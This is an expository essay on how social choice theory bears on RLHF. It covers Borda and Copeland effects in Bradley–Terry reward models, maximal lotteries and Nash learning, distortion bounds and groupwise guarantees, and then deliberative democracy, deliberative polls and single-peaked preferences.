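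On this reading, a vote is an estimate of a fact. Of the 100 people, 60 chose answer A and 40 chose B. If exactly one answer states a tax rule correctly, both were equally likely to be correct beforehand, and each person is right 60% of the time, the odds that A is correct are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The 40 people who chose B made a mistake, so their disagreement is noise and a chatbot should give answer A almost every time.

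A vote can also express the voter's own interest. If A and B are two policies for how the chatbot answers legal questions, the 40 people who vote for B haven't made a mistake, because B suits them better. The group has to settle this disagreement, and collecting more votes won't remove it. Majority rule can settle it, but ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If 60 people would gain 1 each from A and 40 would lose 2 each, A wins the vote and lowers total welfare by 20. Weighting each vote by what the voter has at stake would maximise total welfare, but that again requires comparing gains and losses between people.

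The Bradley–Terry model gives the same gap between scores whether the minority was wrong or was outvoted, so an engineer can't tell from the scores which happened.

Even on factual questions, annotators who share a bias violate Condorcet's assumption that voters make mistakes independently. Adding more annotators may then raise the majority's accuracy only to a ceiling below 100%.

### Applying the theorems to RLHF

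*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) uses Arrow's and Sen's theorems to argue that RLHF cannot align an AI system with everyone by democratic means. Arrow's theorem gives this argument some support. A reward model gives each reply a number, so its ranking can't contain a cycle, and any method that combines people's full rankings into such a ranking must break one of Arrow's other conditions. The Borda count, which standard reward training resembles, breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Mishra sensibly recommends that developers publish their voting rules. However, Arrow's theorem rules out only a rule that meets every condition, so some of the remaining rules can still be better than others.

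Mishra's own examples don't work as described. One has three groups of annotators who rank three outputs:

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 45% | 2, 3, 1 |
| 25% | 3, 1, 2 |

In Mishra's example, output 2 wins under plurality rule because it has the most first choices, and the head-to-head majorities form a cycle. Mishra instead says that plurality rule selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. Output 1 would win a run-off held after eliminating the output with the fewest first choices, so the example still shows that different rules can pick different winners.

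A bigger problem is that the example for Sen's theorem contains no paradox. Annotator A ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency. But the order 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the only unanimous preference, which is for 3 over 1.

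Sen's theorem holds without this example, but it supports a weaker claim than Mishra's conclusion that any agent trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved only that some combinations of preferences create a conflict. A chatbot can respect many private preferences at once by answering each user in the style she likes. Sen's problem arises when people also care about the answers others receive.

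Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more careful about the differences between an election and a training run:

| | Election in social choice theory | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A short, fixed list | Every possible prompt and reply |
| Participants | All the voters | A sample of evaluators, who may not be representative |
| Input | Often a full ranking from each voter | Comparisons of a few pairs |
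| Output | A winner, or several | A score for any reply, including ones nobody has seen |

Some researchers conclude that the classical conditions of social choice theory need to be restated before they are applied to AI alignment. They model each evaluator as giving a weight to every feature of a text, so that her preferences extend to replies she hasn't read. A condition such as unanimity can then cover unseen replies and people outside the sample. They also suggest adapting distortion, which measures how much average utility a voting rule can lose in the worst case.

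One paper's version of Condorcet's condition requires the reward model to score one reply above another when the average strength of preference favours it. The paper describes this as capturing majority preference, but the two can differ. If 60 people prefer A by 1 and 40 prefer B by 2, the majority favours A but the average favours B. The restated condition is therefore closer to utilitarianism than to majority rule, and it assumes that strength of preference can be compared between people.

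Dai and Fleisig argue that Arrow's theorem does not make public input hopeless, because which of its conditions matter depends on the decision. They separate preferences that a developer can satisfy user by user, such as how to explain a mathematics problem, from judgments that must apply to everyone. This distinction is more useful than Mishra's general impossibility result, since much of the disagreement about style doesn't require a vote.

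Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, accept that society has no complete ranking for an AI system to follow on judgments that must apply to everyone. They distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone it affects. They argue that social alignment should rest on a partial ordering, made up of the comparisons on which almost everyone agrees. For example, society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B against C. A system that chooses B when A is available is then misaligned, but the ordering doesn't determine how it should choose between B and C. People may agree to leave that choice to the operator. Otherwise it remains contentious, and political institutions have to settle it.

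This is a reasonable response to Arrow, since it gives up completeness and keeps what people agree on. But when there are many options, even near-universal agreement can produce a cycle. Suppose 20 people rank 20 options, each starting one place further along the same circular list. Then 19 of the 20 prefer the first option to the second, 19 prefer the second to the third, and so on until 19 prefer the twentieth to the first. Requiring unanimity would prevent such cycles, but one dissenter could then remove any comparison from the ordering.

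Korinek and Balwit also treat rights as a common way to express partial social preferences. Rights can conflict with unanimous preferences, as in the example of Lewd and Prude, so a designer who includes both needs to decide which takes priority. The designer also needs to know why people agree, because the bridge in Mongin's example would pass a test of universal agreement.

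## The voting rule inside reward learning

Developers who fit one Bradley–Terry model to labels from people who disagree are also choosing a rule for combining those people's preferences. If the model can give each reply any score, that rule is the Borda count, which scores an option by how often people rank it above the others.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

The proof in the survey by Halpern and colleagues starts from one prompt and a fixed list of replies. Suppose developers compare every pair equally often and know what share of people prefer each reply to each of the others. As before, σ is the S-shaped curve that turns the gap between two replies' scores into the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other.

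If training raises reply A's score slightly, the loss on A's comparisons with another reply z changes in proportion to a difference: the predicted chance that A beats z, minus the share of people who actually prefer A. At the best fit, no small change lowers the total loss, so these differences add up to zero:

sum over z of P(A preferred to z) = sum over z of σ(r(A) − r(z))

The left side is A's Borda score. If we count a comparison of a reply with itself as half a win on both sides of the equation, the sum on the right runs over the same list for every reply, and only r(A) differs. Because σ is increasing, a reply with a higher r has a larger sum and so a higher Borda score, which means the fitted scores rank the replies in exactly the Borda order. Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929 to rate players from tournament results.

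Suppose five people rank three colours for a button. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red gets 7 points (five against green and two against blue), blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to each of the other colours, which makes blue the Condorcet winner.

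A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rankings gives red a score of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Chance predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |

Each colour's predicted wins add up to the right total, but the reward model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. Training can make this worse. If the language model starts out equally likely to name each colour and the drift penalty is weak (λ = 0.1), it ends up answering "red" about 95% of the time.

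Red is still a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable replies over those backed by a narrower majority. Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Developers may not intend the change, since the step looks like data cleaning. Blue wins two such votes, red one and green none, so the winner changes to blue.

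### When near-copies change the winner

A reply's Borda score depends on which other replies it is compared with. Red leads only because it does so well against green. If green made up less than a fifth of the colours drawn for comparison, blue would lead.

Now suppose the list contains four shades of blue that people can hardly tell apart, plus one red and one green. People split evenly between any two blues. Red gets 5 points against green and 2 against each blue, for a total of 13. Each blue gets 3 points against red, 3 against green and 2.5 against each of the other three blues, for a total of 13.5. The blues now lead, although nobody has changed their mind about any colour.

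Language models routinely produce this situation because they can word one answer in many ways. The number of versions annotators see depends on how developers sample and filter the replies, and has little to do with what anyone prefers. Developers can easily remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed giving less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. They place the replies in a mathematical space where similar ones are close together, and give each a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearest to it. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. If red covers a third of the space, green a third, and the four blues together a third, red leads again. They proved that, with this weighting and a small penalty on large scores, a near-copy gets almost the same score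 as the original and hardly changes the other replies' scores. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually as replies change.

Someone still has to decide which replies are close. A measure based on wording could treat two medical answers as copies even if they give different doses.

### A reply that everyone prefers can score lower

The Borda proof assumes that each reply's score can be set independently. Real reward models, however, have to score replies that nobody has labelled, so they calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every reply. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model can violate even unanimity, by scoring one reply below another that every annotator likes less. Their proof covers models that add up weighted features, under a broad family of training losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. According to Halpern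 and colleagues, later work extended the result to richer models.

For example, suppose a reward model's only inputs are the number of words of background and the number of words of worked example in each reply. Four people in five like both, and value a word of example three times as much as a word of background. The fifth wants short replies, and values each word of background at −1 and each word of example at −1.1. Everyone always chooses the reply they prefer.

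| Reply | Words of background | Words of worked example | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| C | 100 | 200 | 1.80 |
| D | 95 | 102 | −0.01 |

Everyone prefers D to A, but the fitted model scores D below A. The majority prefers D because its two extra words of example add 6 to its value, while having five fewer words of background subtracts only 5. The others prefer D because it is shorter.

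In every other pair, 80% of people choose the longer reply or, between the equally long B and C, the one with more worked example. Those labels don't show that the majority cares three times as much about examples as about background. The fit gives 100 words of background a score of 1.0 and 100 words of example a score of 1.8, so background gets more than half the weight of examples instead of a third. Compared with A, D then loses more points for its five missing words of background than it gains for its two extra words of example. The single comparison between D and A shifts the weights the other way, but only slightly, because the two replies are so similar.

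The error is small here, but no standard voting rule would produce it. A developer could require the fit to match every unanimous comparison, which is possible in this case because weights of 1 and 3 put D above A. But she would have to ask several people about the same pair to find out which comparisons are unanimous, and OpenAI seldom did that for InstructGPT.

### What one comparison per person hides

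Even when the reward model is unrestricted, the labels don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose half of all labels favour reply A and half favour reply B. Everyone might be indifferent and picking at random, or half the population might strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. If each person labels only one pair, both populations produce the same data.

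A developer would want to treat the two populations differently. Either reply will do for the indifferent population. In the divided one, each reply badly disappoints half the users, so a compromise that nobody loves might be better. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are the same, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. A developer who sees only one choice per person can't tell which kind of reply she is looking at.

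Asking each person about the same pair twice can help distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong preferences. If each person's two answers are independent, indifferent people would repeat their first answer half of the time, while people who choose their favourite 99% of the time would repeat theirs 98% of the time. The overall split would still be even in both populations, so developers would have to keep track of who gave which answer. Standard reward training pools all the labels and doesn't use that information.

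Halpern and colleagues describe two formal results, one for people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and one for people who always choose the reply they value more. Both also assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the reply, with weights that differ between people. With a few more mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how the different kinds of people are distributed in the population. A developer could then aim for the highest average utility, a more equal outcome or any other goal that depends on that distribution. Asking people to choose the best of three replies can achieve something similar, and how long they take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

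These methods need steady preferences. If a person reverses her answer because the second question used different words, she will look indifferent.

### Answering with a lottery

Giving each reply a single score ranks the replies, so it must break any majority cycle somewhere. One alternative is to choose a reply at random from a maximal lottery. This is a set of probabilities such that, if we draw one reply from it and another from any rival lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second. John von Neumann's work on two-player games shows that one always exists.

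In Mishra's example, the majority preferences of three groups of annotators form a cycle. Overall, 55% prefer output 1 to output 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1, so the majority margins are 10, 50 and 40 percentage points. The maximal lottery gives output 1 50% of the time, output 2 40% of the time and output 3 10% of the time. Against a rival that always gives output 1, the lottery loses by 10 points when it draws output 2 and wins by 40 when it draws output 3. These cancel out because 0.4 × 10 equals 0.1 × 40. The lottery also ties on average with a rival that always gives output 2 or always gives output 3.

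Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to a language model. Developers train a model to predict which of two replies people prefer, without forcing those predictions into a single ranking. The language model then plays a game against an opponent, which can be another version of itself, and wins when people would prefer its reply. Training aims for an equilibrium in which no opponent can beat the model on average. A penalty keeps both players close to the starting model.

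A chatbot that followed the lottery in Mishra's example would give different answers to people who asked the same question. This is partly justified because, whichever fixed answer it gave, a majority would prefer a particular alternative. Over many conversations, no group would lose every time. The lottery suits ideas for a short story better than tax advice, where people with the same income should hear the same rule.

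The randomness in a maximal lottery doesn't give minorities a proportional share. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, the lottery gives A every time, because A is a Condorcet winner. In the colour example it always gives blue. With λ at 1, RLHF reproduces the 60–40 split only if the starting model gave both replies equally often. If the starting model gave A nine times as often as B, the trained model would give A 93% of the time.

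In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "preference collapse" when training concentrates on the favoured replies at the expense of minority preferences. They propose a different regulariser, the term that restrains training, to keep a model's replies diverse. Their aim differs from that of Nash learning, which looks for replies that no alternative can beat.

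Under maximal lotteries, adding exact copies of a reply doesn't change the total probability of that reply and its copies. Adding near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are to the original.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Distortion is one way to compare these methods. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of the best achievable average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) was the first paper to analyse alignment methods systematically in this way. In its model, each person has her own utilities between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). As in the noisily rational choice formula, β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. If she picks a reply with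 utility 1 over a reply with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

Some loss of welfare is unavoidable when each person gives one comparison. Suppose there are many replies, and about 19% of people value one of them, S, at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81% value S at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the first group almost always chooses S, while the second group's preference against S is so weak that it still chooses S 39% of the time. Overall, S wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other replies also split evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes S from the rest. But S has an average utility of 0.187 and the others only 0.081, so a method that can't identify S gets less than half the possible welfare.

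Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/4) / (σ(β) − ½)

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. They also prove that Nash learning achieves it.

The proof for Nash learning uses the shape of σ. As the gap between two utilities grows from 0 to 1, the chance of choosing the better reply rises from ½ to σ(β), steeply at first and then more slowly. The initial slope is β/4, and a straight line between the two ends has a slope of σ(β) − ½. For a person who values one reply at u and another at v, it follows that

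σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4)u − (σ(β) − ½)v

Suppose the first reply comes from Nash learning and the second from the best available lottery. People prefer the Nash reply at least half the time, so the left side averages at least zero, and the right side must too. The average utility of Nash learning times β/4 is therefore at least the best average utility times (σ(β) − ½), which is the bound.

Noise in people's choices helps reveal how much they care, because they choose less consistently when they care less. If people always picked the reply they valued more, β would be infinite and their choices would show nothing about how much they cared. The bound would also be infinite.

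The table compares the methods for large β. In this analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

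Without a limit on drift, RLHF always gives the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound, or 5.5 when β is 4.6. The exponential result requires a more unusual case. In a simplified version of the example by Gölz and colleagues, 95% of people value reply Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0. The other 5% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Developers draw Z for comparison 99 times as often as X or Y, so X and Y almost always appear against Z. With β at 4.6, X wins 5.1% of its comparisons with Z, while Y wins 5.9% because the 5% who value it strongly prefer it to Z. Y therefore gets a higher score than X, although X would win about 70% of direct comparisons with Y.

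This does no harm if the model can give Z, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the starting model is so unlikely to give Z that training can't make it common within the drift limit, only X and Y are left. RLHF then favours Y, with an average utility of 0.05, over X, with 0.21. As β grows, a smaller minority is enough to distort the fit, and the loss grows exponentially.

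The result also matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two language models' answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the top model can be much less useful on average than another on the list. The possible loss has no limit if developers don't draw the two models in each pair independently. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which samples new and highly ranked models more often.

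### The case for RLHF

Haghtalab also co-wrote a more favourable analysis of RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026). It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies that people compare and the replies that the starting model gives. In the example with X, Y and Z, almost every comparison included Z, which the starting model almost never gave.

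They study a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted scores before developers train the language model on them. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the starting model. For a representative range of drift penalties, they find that distortion grows in proportion to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors, so it becomes extreme only when the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model is extreme. If no reply is more than 20 times as likely in one distribution as in the other, B can be log 20, or about 3.

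With no mismatch, distortion is at most a constant times β. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), this bound requires developers to draw both replies in each comparison independently from the starting model, β to be at least 1, and the number of comparisons to be unlimited. The bound grows with β at the same rate as the Nash bound, but its constant may be larger, so the bounds don't show that the two methods are equally good.

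Oko and colleagues call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which is fair under these conditions. A developer roughly meets the sampling condition if she asks people to compare fresh samples from her own starting model, but may not if she reuses a public collection of other models' replies. The result for matched data also doesn't cover pairs that developers choose in a correlated way.

A simpler reason RLHF often works well is that people often agree. If everyone has the same favourite reply, that reply has the best chance of beating each rival, so it wins the Borda count even if people disagree about the rest. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF's successes have come on tasks where evaluators largely agree. The distortion results describe the worst that could happen in the remaining cases, not what usually happens.

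### One lottery or several

Some groups can also lose out even when average utility is high. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and held back some people's ratings for evaluation. They compared six overlapping groups: everyone in the sample, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the average utility of the best single lottery for that group by the average utility its members got.

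| How the coffee is chosen | Average distortion in the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 |
| At random, each coffee equally likely | 1.12 |
| Lotteries that depend on a person's groups | 1.08 |

Nash learning raised average welfare compared with a random coffee, but lowered it for several groups. The method in the last row keeps a lottery for each group and gives each person a mixture of her groups' lotteries. Each time a person makes a comparison, the method updates the lotteries for her groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, every group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite that the drift limit allows, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

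The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory provided no guarantee, but the losses were still modest. The researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the benefit of separate lotteries may be smaller for other groups.

Separate lotteries work for coffee, a preference that a developer can satisfy user by user, but not for rules that must apply to everyone.

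## Preferences as the result of deliberation

Deliberative democrats are mainly concerned with rules that must apply to everyone. Voting rules and reward models combine people's existing preferences in different ways, but deliberative democrats want people to explain their preferences to one another first. They hold that a collective decision gains authority when people have tested the preferences behind it against reasons that others could accept.

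### The market and the forum

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, argues that social choice theory treats citizens too much like shoppers. A shopper doesn't have to explain why she prefers tea to coffee, because her choice affects only her, but a voter's choice also affects other people, who may fairly object if her preference comes from spite. Elster also distrusts preferences that people form because they have given up on the alternative, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we counted the fox's preference as it stands, we would conclude that keeping the grapes from him did him no harm.

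Elster contrasts this with a simplified version of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that politics should change preferences through public debate. In a debate about the common good, people can't defend a policy by saying that it suits them. They have to give reasons that appeal to others, and after repeating those reasons for long enough, they may come to believe them. If this worked perfectly, everyone would end up with the same preferences, so there would be no need to combine them.

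In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson ask citizens and their representatives to justify decisions with reasons that are mutually acceptable and that everyone can understand. The resulting decision binds everyone for a time but stays open to challenge. Voting, bargaining and executive orders can all settle a question if people can justify using them. Gutmann and Thompson concede that simply adding up preferences gives a definite result and passes no judgment on what anyone wants. They object that it accepts the existing distribution of power and gives citizens no way to change one another's minds about that distribution.

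### Better decisions or legitimate ones

There are two reasons to value deliberation. On the instrumental view, discussion corrects mistakes and leads to better decisions. On the legitimacy view, people who have to live under a rule are owed reasons for it, whether or not the discussion improves the rule.

Suppose two cities adopt the same sensible policy on what a public chatbot may say about the law. One city hears objections and answers them, while the other announces the policy without explanation. The second city has lost nothing on the instrumental view, but on the legitimacy view its residents have a complaint even if they like the policy.

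The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the best-known statement of the legitimacy view in 1989. In a line quoted in *Democratic legitimacy and deliberative theory*, he says an outcome's legitimacy depends on whether it could win "free and reasoned agreement among equals". This test is hard to apply because the agreement is hypothetical, so somebody has to judge what free and equal people would agree to. Gutmann and Thompson accept that their version rests on a moral principle, reciprocity, and isn't neutral between all views.

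Most deliberative democrats hold both views, but evidence bears on them differently. A study showing that people learn from discussion supports the instrumental view. It can also show whether a particular discussion treated people as equals, but it can't establish that anyone is owed reasons.

### How discussion can change a preference

Gutmann and Thompson describe how Oregon tried to ration health care in the early 1990s. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, to decide what Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, would cover. Capping a tooth ranked much higher than removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, and most observers thought the new one was better.

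Sometimes people change their minds because they learn a fact. Seeing which treatments the projected budget would cut made Oregon's legislators less willing to accept the cuts.

Having to justify a view in public can also change it. Officials could explain the original ranking as good value for money, but they couldn't defend it to people who thought an operation for appendicitis mattered more than treating a tooth. Public justification discourages selfish arguments more than it changes selfish motives. Elster points out that a group can often find an economic theory in which the policy that benefits it is also the only way to serve everyone, and may sincerely believe the theory.

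Hearing from the people affected can bring out harms that nobody else had considered. In Oregon, the poor citizens whose treatment was at stake were absent from the process, which Gutmann and Thompson consider a glaring defect.

Discussion can also add an option. The Oregon meetings were supposed to rank treatments within a fixed budget, but some participants objected that the rationing applied only to poor people. The legislature eventually raised the budget. No voting rule could have produced that result from rankings of the treatments, because a larger budget wasn't one of the options. Oregon is a single case with no comparison group, so it illustrates these mechanisms but is weak evidence that they work.

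### A weekend with 343 Australians

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to measure how discussion changes people's views. Researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then meet for a weekend to talk in randomly assigned small groups and put questions to panels of competing experts and policymakers. Moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and don't steer the group towards agreement. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again.

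In 1999 Australia held a referendum on replacing the Queen as head of state with a president appointed by parliament. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports the first choices of participants in a deliberative poll on the question. The percentages leave out the few participants without a recorded first choice.

| First choice | Before | After |
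|---|---|---|
| A president elected by the public | 170 (52%) | 67 (20%) |
| A president appointed by parliament | 69 (21%) | 209 (64%) |
| The Queen | 91 (28%) | 51 (16%) |

The average share of correct answers to 12 factual questions rose from 52% to 76%. Such large changes in one weekend suggest that many of the original answers were not firmly held. In the referendum itself, Australians voted to keep the Queen.

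*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the result of a deliberative poll as a hypothetical public will, or what people would think if they had a better chance to consider the issue. The gap between the poll and the referendum shows that this can differ from how the public votes. Informed preferences are hypothetical too, but in a deliberative poll researchers can watch real people form their views. This makes the poll useful on the instrumental view. It is less useful on the legitimacy view, because the millions of Australians who did not take part heard none of the reasons that changed the participants' minds. Revel and Pénigaud also note that the organisers fix the options in advance, so a deliberative poll on Oregon's list might never have recorded the demand for a bigger budget.

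### Five voters and one scale

Deliberation can also change how people's preferences relate to one another, even if nobody's favourite changes. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe disagreed about whether a public chatbot should answer legal questions briefly, answer them in full or refer people to a lawyer. Suppose Dev and Emma join them.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
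| Ana | Brief, full, referral | Brief, full, referral |
| Ben | Full, referral, brief | Full, brief, referral |
| Chloe | Referral, brief, full | Referral, brief, full |
| Dev | Full, referral, brief | Full, brief, referral |
| Emma | Referral, brief, full | Referral, brief, full |

Before the discussion, the majority preferences form a cycle: brief answers beat full ones (3 to 2), full answers beat referrals (3 to 2) and referrals beat brief answers (4 to 1). Ben and Dev rank brief answers last because they think a partial answer is worse than none. During the discussion, all five come to see the question as how much legal help the chatbot should give, with referrals at one end, full answers at the other and brief answers in between. Ben and Dev still want full answers, but they now prefer brief answers to referrals because they would rather have some help than none. Brief answers then beat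 both alternatives 3 to 2.

The new preferences are single-peaked, which means that a person likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in a given direction. The definition doesn't fix how she ranks options on opposite sides of her favourite, so Ana could have put either full answers or referrals second.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why this removes cycles. If we line up the five people by their favourites, we get referral, referral, brief, full, full, and Ana is in the middle. When brief answers compete with an option on one side of the scale, Ana votes for them, and so does everyone whose favourite lies on the other side. Together they are always a majority, so the middle voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. If we remove some options, everyone's preferences over the rest are still single-peaked, so there must be a winner among those too. A cycle would be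 a set of options with no winner, which is therefore impossible. (The argument assumes an odd number of voters, which rules out ties.)

### Riker's challenge to the popular will

The political scientist William Riker thought Arrow's theorem and related results showed that phrases like "the will of the people" refer to nothing. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and even when they don't, the winner can depend on the voting rule. Riker concluded in 1982 that populism, by which he meant the demand that governments carry out the people's will, fails "merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013).

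Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, reports that some democrats replied that cycles were good for democracy, while others dismissed social choice theory as irrelevant. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, accept the theorems and argue that they show why democracy needs deliberation, since discussion can help create the conditions under which voting gives a meaningful result. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, had already suggested that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked.

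List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, breaks deliberation into three steps, which we can apply to a debate about electricity. People first agree on what the disagreement is about, such as how much to pay for cleaner air. They then agree on where each option belongs on that scale, with coal as cheap and dirty, wind as expensive and clean (as it was in the 1990s), and natural gas in between. Finally, each person chooses her preferred point on the scale and ranks the options by their distance from it. List calls the shared scale a meta-consensus. People can agree on it while disagreeing about which option is best, and majority voting can then select the middle option.

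Riker conceded that a shared view of the political dimension would guarantee a transitive result, but he expected such agreement only on "issues of minor importance". Other critics doubt that most issues fit on a single scale. In reply, List argues that weaker conditions also prevent cycles. For example, it is enough if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last.

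This is a good answer to the problem of cycles, but a weaker one to the problem of competing rules. After their discussion, two of the five people want full answers most, two want referrals and one wants brief answers. A ballot that counted only first choices would tie full answers with referrals and eliminate brief answers, even though brief answers would beat each of them in a head-to-head majority vote. Single-peaked preferences give the group a good reason to use head-to-head votes, but the group still has to choose that rule.

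### What nine polls found

List, Luskin and colleagues tested the theory with nine deliberative polls, which asked people to rank options on 13 issues. In a large group, somebody nearly always breaks the pattern, so they measured how close each group came to it. They found the scale that fitted the most people and recorded the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it. Among the five people above, the share rises from 80% before the discussion, when everyone but Ana fits a scale with referral in the middle, to 100% afterwards. If nobody is indifferent between options, the share can't fall below two thirds with three options, or one third with four.

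The next table groups the issues by how much public attention they had received. The last two columns compare participants who knew more at the end of the weekend with those who knew less. These columns cover only ten of the 13 issues, because three polls included too few factual questions.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Change, everyone | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
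|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, sharing property taxes in New Haven) | 7 | 49% | +14 points | +21 | +13 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 31% | +12 points | +13 | +10 |
| High (the Australian and British heads of state, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 75% | −1 point | +8 | −11 |

The biggest change was on sharing property taxes between New Haven and its neighbouring towns, where the share rose from 52% to 80%. The four options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they were easy to put in order. An experiment within this poll suggests that discussion caused the increase. Half of the 132 participants discussed taxes before the airport, and the other half discussed the airport first. In both halves, most or all of the increase on taxes came during the session about taxes, so the briefing materials alone can't explain it.

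After deliberation, agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues that List, Luskin and colleagues studied, and on average it fell slightly. This supports the idea that people can agree on what a dispute is about without agreeing on how to settle it.

The Australian poll is an apparent exception, since the share of participants whose rankings fitted a single scale fell from 83% to 78%. Before the weekend, the best-fitting scale put an elected president between an appointed one and the Queen. Afterwards, it put the appointed president in the middle. The better-informed participants adopted the new scale, and the share in that group rose from 79% to 88%. Many of the others still had rankings that fitted the old scale, and the share among them fell from 86% to 68%. This fits the theory, but people who know more at the end of a weekend may also differ from the rest in education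 or interest, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning caused the change.

The study gives less support to the claim that deliberation protects democracy from cycles. All 13 groups already had a Condorcet winner before they deliberated, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. But discussion changed the winner on eight of the 13 issues. For anyone who wants to know what the public prefers, these changes seem more important than the risk of a cycle.

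### Where discussion can go wrong

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew attention to group polarisation, in which people take a more extreme position after talking to one another, as when a mildly conservative group becomes strongly conservative. List replies that researchers have seen this mainly in groups of like-minded people, whereas deliberative polls mix participants at random. Good moderation may help even like-minded groups. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites evidence that deliberation can lastingly reduce hostility between political opponents. Polarised preferences can still be single-peaked, so a rise in the shares in the table doesn't show that people have moved closer together.

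Conformity is harder to detect, because it looks like agreement. Elster would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous, since people may change their real preferences when they see which way the majority is going. Conformity can also make a group's decision less accurate. Suppose discussion raises each person's chance of being right about a factual question from 60% to 70%, but only because all 101 members of a group adopt one speaker's opinion. The majority would then be right 70% of the time, compared with about 98% if they had voted independently without discussion. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by not asking for a consensus and by having everyone fill in a questionnaire at the end. The fall in agreement on most of the 13 issues also suggests that pressure to conform was not strong overall, though it could have been within some of the small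 groups.

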